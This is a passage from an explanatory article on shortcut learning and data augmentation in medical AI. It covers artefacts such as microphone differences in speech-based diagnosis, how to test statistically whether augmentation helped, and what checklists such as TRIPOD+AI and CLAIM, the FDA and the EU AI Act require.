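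| Training | Chest, noise | Chest, fixed square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked data | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Marked data | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.645 | 0.557 |
| Marked data, rotations and flips | 0.426 | 0.683 | 0.670 | 0.635 |
| Marked data, CutMix | 0.526 | 0.692 | 0.650 | 0.561 |
| Marked data, with teacher | 0.733 | 0.759 | 0.727 | 0.697 |

The student did about as well as a network trained entirely on unmarked data. The chest results are convincing, but the outside skin test had only 138 images, so small differences there mean little. The comparison also favours the teacher method, because none of the other methods trained on marked data had unmarked images to learn from. Boland and colleagues list neither the teacher alone nor a network trained on the marked and unmarked images together among their comparison methods. Either might have achieved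 part of the gain more simply.

The student did much worse when it matched only the teacher's final predictions. On X-rays with noise, its AUC was 0.606, compared with 0.689 when it also matched the teacher at five intermediate layers.

The experiments also show how reweighting can fail when exceptions are scarce. With a 95% link, each class had at most about 70 exceptions among the X-rays and about 28 among the skin images. Boland and colleagues tested GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, and Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to samples that a first model got wrong. Just Train Twice needs no artefact labels, but if the first model memorises the whole training set, few misclassified samples remain to be given more weight.

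On X-rays with a fixed square, the network's sensitivity to disease differed by 91 percentage points depending on whether the square matched the usual pattern. The gap was 98 points with GroupDRO, 95 with Just Train Twice and 9 with the teacher method. The researchers didn't tune the two reweighting methods for these data, so better settings might narrow the difference.

As few as 56 unmarked skin images were enough for the teacher to reduce the shortcut substantially, but its data had to be very clean. In another X-ray experiment, marking 5% of the teacher's positive images, about 15 at most, noticeably harmed the student if the mark was noise or a fixed square. A developer who knows of only one artefact may easily leave that many images with a different artefact in the teacher's data.

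In the running example, the closest equivalent to clean data is a matched set of 20 speakers, five for each combination of diagnosis and microphone. A teacher model trained on so few people would probably learn too little about the disease to be useful.

### Pretrained models still learn shortcuts

Starting from a pretrained model can reduce overfitting even when the artefact is unknown. But the model can still learn a shortcut, as the silence test on the Pitt recordings showed for wav2vec 2.0. Freezing the pretrained weights is not a reliable remedy either. In the dysarthria study, the frozen model avoided the artefact but also failed to detect the disease.

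Boland and colleagues replaced their specialist teacher with a network pretrained on everyday photographs. The student's AUC fell in all six comparisons, though it stayed higher than with ordinary training. Penalising confident predictions in the intermediate layers, without a teacher, matched or beat the pretrained teacher in four of the six. Much of the pretrained teacher's benefit may therefore have come from discouraging overconfidence.

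### Removing the speaker's identity from speech

Speech researchers have used similar penalties to make a model's features less informative about who is talking, mainly to stop the model from memorising voices and often also to protect privacy. These penalties do not address microphone artefacts, which can remain after every speaker cue has been removed.

Removing all information about a speaker's identity can also remove information about the diagnosis. If each person has only one diagnosis, the speaker determines the label, so features that predict the label must contain some information about the speaker. This overlap may not be just a peculiarity of the datasets, as *Manifestation of depression in speech* (Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues, 2023) reports that signs of depression overlap with the features used to recognise speakers.

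*Enhancing accuracy and privacy in speech-based depression detection through speaker disentanglement* (Ravi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained networks to detect depression using 107 speakers from DAIC-WOZ, with a second output that predicted the speaker's identity. One version of the method increased that output's error, as in adversarial training, and three others pushed it towards giving all 107 speakers the same probability. The researchers tested all four versions with nine combinations of audio features and networks.

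Their best F1, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed classes, was 0.80 on a validation set of 35 speakers that they had also used to guide training. A majority vote of five models produced this score, compared with 0.69 without the speaker penalty. When the researchers averaged the models' predictions instead, the penalty raised F1 only from 0.579 to 0.580.

On the separate test set, this version did worse with the penalty, scoring 0.460 compared with 0.515. Across all the combinations, 30 of 36 results improved, but the best was only 0.553. If 30% of the test speakers were depressed, tossing a coin would score about 0.48. The test set had about 47 people, so the improvements could easily be chance. The fact that most results improved is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 36 came from the same people.

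In a later study, *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (Yan, Simons and Urovi, 2026), adversarial training made speakers much harder to distinguish but did not improve flare-up detection in new speakers, where the AUC stayed at 0.60. Each of the 21 patients contributed equal numbers of recordings from stable periods and flare-ups, so a speaker's identity did not predict whether a recording came from a flare-up. The AUC for telling asthma flare-ups from COPD flare-ups rose from 0.65 to 0.73. The researchers call this gain significant, but both tests used only five patients, and a different five could give another result.

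Yan and colleagues also converted every recording to the same artificial voice, which lowered the flare-up AUC from 0.62 to 0.44. They interpret the drop as evidence that the classifier had relied on speaker cues. But no test speaker was in the training set, so the conversion seems at least as likely to have removed signs of the disease. In Ravi and colleagues' study, the same kind of conversion slightly raised F1 for depression, from 0.608 to 0.624.

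The privacy results are stronger. In *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation*, Kenne, Anaadumba and Alam (2026) reduced speaker identification to near chance on the Pitt corpus while detecting dementia with an AUC of 0.86. Because the silences in the Pitt recordings contain a strong artefact, this AUC alone cannot show that the remaining features describe dementia.

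### Reweight, recruit or augment?

In the running example, reweighting puts half the total weight on ten people, so one unusual voice or mistaken diagnosis among them can noticeably change the model.

Suppose the researchers can recruit another 20 people. The table compares ways of using them, based on the earlier formula for the effective size of a weighted sample. The formula strictly applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide to training.

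| Training data | Speakers used | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Original speakers, exceptions weighted by 9 | 100 | 36 |
| 20 more in the original proportions, exceptions weighted by 9 | 120 | 43 |
| 10 more patients on phones and 10 more controls at the clinic, exceptions weighted by 3 | 120 | 90 |
| 20 more controls at the clinic, phone recordings left out, classes weighted equally | 70 | 64 |

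Recruiting 20 people who break the link between microphone and diagnosis raises the effective sample size from 36 to 90, whereas recruiting 20 in the original proportions raises it by only seven. Even without weights, the 20 who break the link would reduce the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5.

The last option has a lower effective number but may be the best for this clinic, which will record everyone on its own microphone. With 45 patients and 25 controls recorded there, the developer can leave out the phone recordings. Healthy controls are usually easier to recruit than patients. Müller and Berens cite DeGrave and colleagues' finding that a smaller dataset, chosen to avoid confounding, can generalise better than a larger one.

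Recruiting new controls can also deal with artefacts that nobody has identified. Controls recorded at the clinic share its microphone, room, background noise and software with the patients, whereas augmentation changes only the differences the developer has thought to simulate. The new controls must follow the same procedure as the patients, because recording them all on a different day or with a different operator could introduce another artefact.

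If new patients are hard to find, the researchers can ask existing patients to record themselves on their phones, and existing controls to visit the clinic. This weakens the link between microphone and diagnosis but adds no information about how the disease varies between people. The new recordings may also differ from the old ones if a patient's condition has changed.

Augmentation is the better choice when the artefact is well understood and easy to simulate but the missing patients are unavailable. For example, a developer studying a rare disease treated at one hospital may be able to simulate other microphones with the help of healthy volunteers. If both options are possible, recruiting even a few exceptional speakers gives the developer real recordings to check the simulation against.

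## Measure whether augmentation helped

To find out whether augmentation improved a model, a developer has to train it with and without the synthetic samples and compare the two versions on the same real patients. Adding samples often changes other things, such as how long the model trains and how many settings the developer tries, and any of these can raise the score. On a small test set, chance alone can easily produce a gain of five percentage points.

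### The comparison, step by step

1. Before looking at any results, choose one main measure, such as AUC, and the smallest gain that would matter in the clinic.
2. Use the same training and test patients for every version of the model, and test only on real samples.
3. Train the four versions in the table below, all with the same type of model.
4. Try the same number of settings for each version, and choose among them using patients held out from the training set.
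5. Give every version the same maximum number of training steps.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds and several patient-level splits, using the same seeds and splits for every version.
7. Calculate the difference between versions on the same patients, with a confidence interval computed over patients.

| Version | What a comparison with the last version shows |
|---|---|
| Real samples only | The total effect of everything the developer added |
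| Real samples and plain copies, with the same size and class balance as the last version | Whether the gain comes only from balance or repetition |
| Real samples and standard transformations | Whether the generated samples add anything |
| Real samples, standard transformations and generated samples | – |

Step 5 matters because developers often count training in passes through the data. In the running example, 80 training speakers provide 800 recordings, so one pass in batches of 32 takes 25 steps. After tenfold augmentation, it takes 250. Twenty passes give the model trained with augmentation 5,000 steps and the model trained without it 500. The model without augmentation might improve with 5,000 steps, or it might overfit. The fairest solution is to stop each model at its best point on the held-out training patients, with the same maximum number of steps for both.

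For step 7, the developer combines each patient's recordings into one prediction. The software then draws patients from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, and calculates the difference in AUC between the two models on that sample. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. This method is called the percentile bootstrap. André, Heitz and colleagues (*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, 2026) compared ways of computing intervals on 24 imaging tasks and found the percentile bootstrap the most dependable across different measures. They tested intervals for single scores, but the same procedure works for differences.

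Training with more seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few test patients. Suppose that retraining changes the measured gain by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that choosing a different 100 test patients changes it by 3.8. With one training run, the total uncertainty is √(3² + 3.8²) = 4.8 points. Ten runs reduce it to 3.9, and a thousand runs only to 3.8. If a paper reports a tiny standard error over 50 combinations of seed and split, it has probably counted the same patients 50 times.

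### What 20 test speakers can show

Suppose a model classifies 16 of 20 test speakers correctly. For such small test sets, André and colleagues found that the Wilson interval was the most reliable for accuracy. If *p̂* is the observed accuracy, *n* the number of patients and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

[ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a model classifies 16 of 20 test speakers correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 58% to 92%. A gain of five percentage points means the augmented model classified one more speaker correctly.

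Comparing two models on the same patients is more informative than comparing two separate intervals, because only the patients on whom the models disagree affect the result. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the probability that the apparently better model is no better. The paper computes it by simulation, but it simplifies to a coin-tossing problem. If only the new model is right for *a* patients and only the old one for *b*, the probability equals the chance of getting at least *a* + 1 heads in *a* + *b* + 1 tosses of a fair coin. If the models differ on one patient, this is the chance of two heads in two tosses, or 25%. If they differ on five patients and the new model is right for three of them, it is 34%.

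The same reasoning gives the number of patients a developer would need. Let *d* be the true gain in accuracy and *D* the share of patients on whom exactly one model is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number is approximately

*n* = (1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − *d*²))² / *d*²

| Patients on whom exactly one model is right | Patients needed, five-point gain | Patients needed, ten-point gain |
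|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 75 |
| 15% | 470 | 115 |
| 25% | 780 | 195 |
| 31% | 970 | 240 |

The calculation assumes two finished models, independent patients and one prediction per patient. The disagreement rate is hard to guess, so a developer should estimate it from a pilot comparison. The last row uses a figure from Christodoulou and colleagues, who compared five network architectures on 12 tasks and found that two models were both right in a median of 67% of cases. If their accuracies were 80% and 85%, exactly one would be right in 13% + 18% = 31% of cases. Two versions of the same network probably agree more often than that. If the two versions were tested on different patients, detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% would take about 900 patients per version.

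AUC and balanced accuracy need large test sets too. In the study by André and colleagues, a 95% interval for classification typically needed about 250 cases to be 0.1 wide. For AUC, the typical interval was still wider than 0.05 with 1,000 cases. Segmentation needed only about 50 cases for a width of 0.1, because each scan's score is based on thousands of pixels rather than a single right or wrong answer.

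### How often published gains could be chance

Christodoulou and colleagues examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical imaging. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for statistical significance. The median gain in accuracy was 0.01, and the median classification test set had 500 images. Among the classification papers that gave enough information for an estimate, the researchers put the probability of a false claim above 5% for 86%. They calculate that detecting a gain of 0.01 would require at least eight times as many test images.

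The 86% figure comes from 43 papers and is probably too high. The researchers didn't have the individual predictions, so they assumed that both models were right in 67% of cases, or in the nearest possible share. Two models with accuracies of 96% and 95% must both be right in at least 91% of cases, so the method uses 91%, which implies that the models never fail on the same image. In practice, some images are difficult for every model.

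The typical paper's gain remains uncertain even under a more realistic assumption. A gain of 0.01 on 500 images means five more images classified correctly. If the models disagree on only 21 images, with the new one right on 13 and the old one on 8, the coin formula gives a 14% probability that the new model is no better. The true probability may be higher, because several images can come from one patient.

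Readers usually can't do better calculations themselves. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), by many of the same researchers, found that only one of the conference's 221 segmentation papers reported a confidence interval, and more than half reported no measure of variability.

### Compare the internal and external gains

A developer should run the comparison twice, once on held-out patients from the original source and once on patients from another site. External scores are usually lower, whatever the training method. Suleman and colleagues cite a review of 86 deep-learning models in radiology, of which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in performance. Readers can therefore learn little about whether augmentation helped from the augmented model's external score unless the paper also gives the score without augmentation.

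| Gain on the original source | Gain at another site | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Less overfitting, or useful new variation | Whether both sites share the same artefact |
| Yes | None | Less overfitting to features that matter only at the original site | Whether the external test could detect a gain of this size |
| Yes | Loss | Augmentation reinforced an artefact, or damaged a sign that matters more elsewhere | The swap test described below |
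| None or loss | Yes | The model relies less on a shortcut, or copes better with new equipment | Whether the gain recurs at a third site |

Augmentation can lower a model's score on the original source and still improve the model. In the running example, the microphone rule is right for 90% of people in the original source but only 20% at the clinic, where it labels everyone a patient. Suppose augmentation produces a model that ignores the microphone and recognises the disease with 80% accuracy everywhere. It scores 10 percentage points lower on the original source but 60 points higher at the clinic. Choosing between the models by their score on the original source would mean discarding the better one.

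A statistically significant internal gain and a non-significant external gain don't necessarily differ from each other. If the internal gain is 4 points with a standard error of 1.5, and the external gain is 0 with a standard error of 4, the difference is 4 points with a standard error of √(1.5² + 4²) ≈ 4.3, which is compatible with the same benefit at both sites.

The multiple sclerosis study by Brugnara and colleagues shows why all four numbers matter. Generated lesions raised the external AUC, but the review by Suleman and colleagues lists an internal AUC only for the model trained with those lesions, so readers can't tell from the review whether augmentation helped at both sites or only at the new one.

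AUC can also hide a change in the kinds of errors a model makes. Suleman and colleagues describe a neck fracture detector that found 85% of fractures in internal testing and 86% in an older group of patients elsewhere, but the share of patients without fractures that it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. A comparison of models trained with and without augmentation should include both measures at the threshold the clinic would use.

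Gains on external data can mislead if the second site has the same artefact. If another hospital also recorded patients on clinic microphones and controls on phones, a model that relied on microphone differences would score well there too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in draft guidance from January 2025 that confounders shared by the development and validation data are particularly hard to identify.

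### Swap, balance or isolate the artefact

Testing the trained model on altered data can show whether augmentation weakened a shortcut. For the running example, the table gives the expected accuracy of a model that uses only the microphone rule and of one that recognises the disease equally well on any microphone.

| Test | Microphone rule | Disease detector |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out speakers with the original mix of microphones | 90% | 80% |
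| Balanced: both groups used each microphone equally often | 50% | 80% |
| Swapped: every voice on the other type of microphone | 10% | 80% |
| Isolated: silence only | 90% | 50% |

The developer should run all four tests on the models with and without augmentation. If augmentation helped, the results move from the left column towards the right one. This silence test shows whether the finished model uses the artefact, whereas the earlier audit trained a new model on silence. However, a network may respond unpredictably to input so unlike its training data.

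If the developer simulated phones during training, the swap test should use recordings from real phones, because a model that handles the simulation may still fail on them.

Swap tests also need fewer patients than a comparison of accuracy, and healthy volunteers can take part. If a developer records 30 volunteers on both microphones at once and no predictions change, they can be fairly confident that switching microphones changes fewer than about 10% of predictions for similar people. But a model that gives everyone the same answer would also pass, so the test can't replace a measurement of accuracy. Comparing the predicted risks is also useful, because a large shift that doesn't cross the threshold leaves the prediction unchanged.

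### Check the predicted risks and the subgroups

Balancing the classes or adding generated patients can distort predicted risks even if the AUC improves. The simplest check is to compare the average predicted risk with the share of test patients who are ill. If 20 of 100 test patients are ill, that share has a standard error of four percentage points. An average predicted risk of 35% is therefore clearly too high, while 24% could be correct.

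The average predicted risk can look right even if the individual risks are too extreme. To detect this, the developer fits a logistic regression that predicts the diagnosis from the log-odds of the model's risks. A slope below 1 means high risks are too high and low ones too low. Both checks need a test set with the same disease prevalence as the clinic. The 50 patients and 50 controls in the running example don't match that prevalence, so the developer would first have to correct for it.

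Results for subgroups are usually very imprecise. In the study by André and colleagues, typical classification intervals for ten cases were about 0.5 wide, so a group of ten older women can reveal a collapse in performance but not a moderate loss. They also found that intervals failed most often when one class was rare in the test set. Developers should still report the number of patients and the change for each subgroup, so that other researchers can pool the figures.

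### Those who need augmentation often can't test it

Kulynych and colleagues point out that developers turn to augmentation because they lack data from the patients they want to serve, but they need that same data to find out whether it worked. In their example, a hospital enlarges its dataset with a pretrained generator and gets better results in cross-validation. When another hospital with different patients adopts the model, the improvement may disappear or reverse, and nobody could have known beforehand. They note that the same problem affects any other attempt to correct unrepresentative data.

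Testing a model takes less data than training one. A developer may have the hundreds of labelled target samples needed for a test but not the thousands needed for training. In that case, augmentation is worth trying because the developer can check whether it helped.

The calculations above support this for fairly large effects. With 300 target patients and disagreement on 15% of them, a developer has a good chance of detecting a gain of about six percentage points, but detecting smaller gains requires more patients. A test on 100 patients is still a useful safeguard. If it shows no difference, the 95% interval extends about 7.6 points in each direction, which rules out a much larger loss.

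The argument fits very small datasets less well. If the researchers in the running example could label data from 300 people at the target clinic, training on some of those people would probably help more than augmenting the original 100. They could compare training with and without augmentation using five-fold cross-validation, each time adding four-fifths of the new speakers to the training set and testing on the rest. If they can reach only 50 new people, they should probably keep them all for testing and rely on the swap test to look for a specific artefact.

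### What checklists and regulators ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the main reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, doesn't mention augmentation or synthetic data, but several of its 27 items still apply. Authors should describe how they processed the data (item 7) and every step in building the model (12c). If they balanced the classes, they should explain why and how, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards (13). They should also justify the sample size (10) and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups (23a).

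The equivalent checklist for imaging is more specific. Item 25 of *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, updated in 2024, covers how researchers augmented the training data, including the types and ranges of transformations. Item 7 includes synthetic images among the data sources to report. Other items cover the level of data splitting (20), statistical uncertainty (29), robustness (30) and external testing (33). Neither checklist has an item for reporting the same model's results without augmentation, so a paper can satisfy both without showing whether augmentation helped.

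Under the FDA's draft guidance, companies that want to sell AI-enabled medical devices in the United States should explain in full how they generated any synthetic data used to support their application and why the data suit the purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the agency also requests a description of any augmentation or synthesis applied to a model's inputs or outputs. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Companies should also describe the recording equipment and analyse relevant subgroups.

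These recommendations are not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. The FDA has made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, and also plans to draft advice on generative AI.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent conformity assessment. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they prepare their data, examine the data for bias, and use datasets that are sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The article doesn't mention augmentation, and it mentions synthetic data only in a rule on sensitive personal data, which providers may use to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The original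 law applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, so developers should check which date now applies.

### A checklist for judging a published claim

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| How many patients were in the test set? | The paper counts only images or recordings, or claims a five-point gain from 20 people |
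| Did the researchers split by patient before augmenting? | They balanced the data first, or trained the generator on test patients |
| Where did the new information come from? | A generator trained on the same few dozen patients supposedly made the data more representative |
| What did they compare the augmented model with? | The only baseline has no plain copies and no standard transformations |
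| Did every version get the same tuning and training steps? | The paper describes tuning only for the augmented model |
| How many seeds and splits did they use? | They trained once, or reported the best run |
| Is there an interval for the difference, computed over patients? | Bold type marks the winner, or the only "±" comes from repeated runs |
| Did they test both versions at another site? | Only the augmented model has an external score |
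| Did they look for artefacts before and after augmentation? | Nobody tested silence, backgrounds or swapped equipment |
| Are the predicted risks still correct? | The classes were balanced for training, and the paper reports only accuracy or F1 |
| Who gained and who lost? | The paper gives one average, or subgroup results without patient numbers |
| Could another team repeat the augmentation? | The types, ranges or number of synthetic samples are missing |
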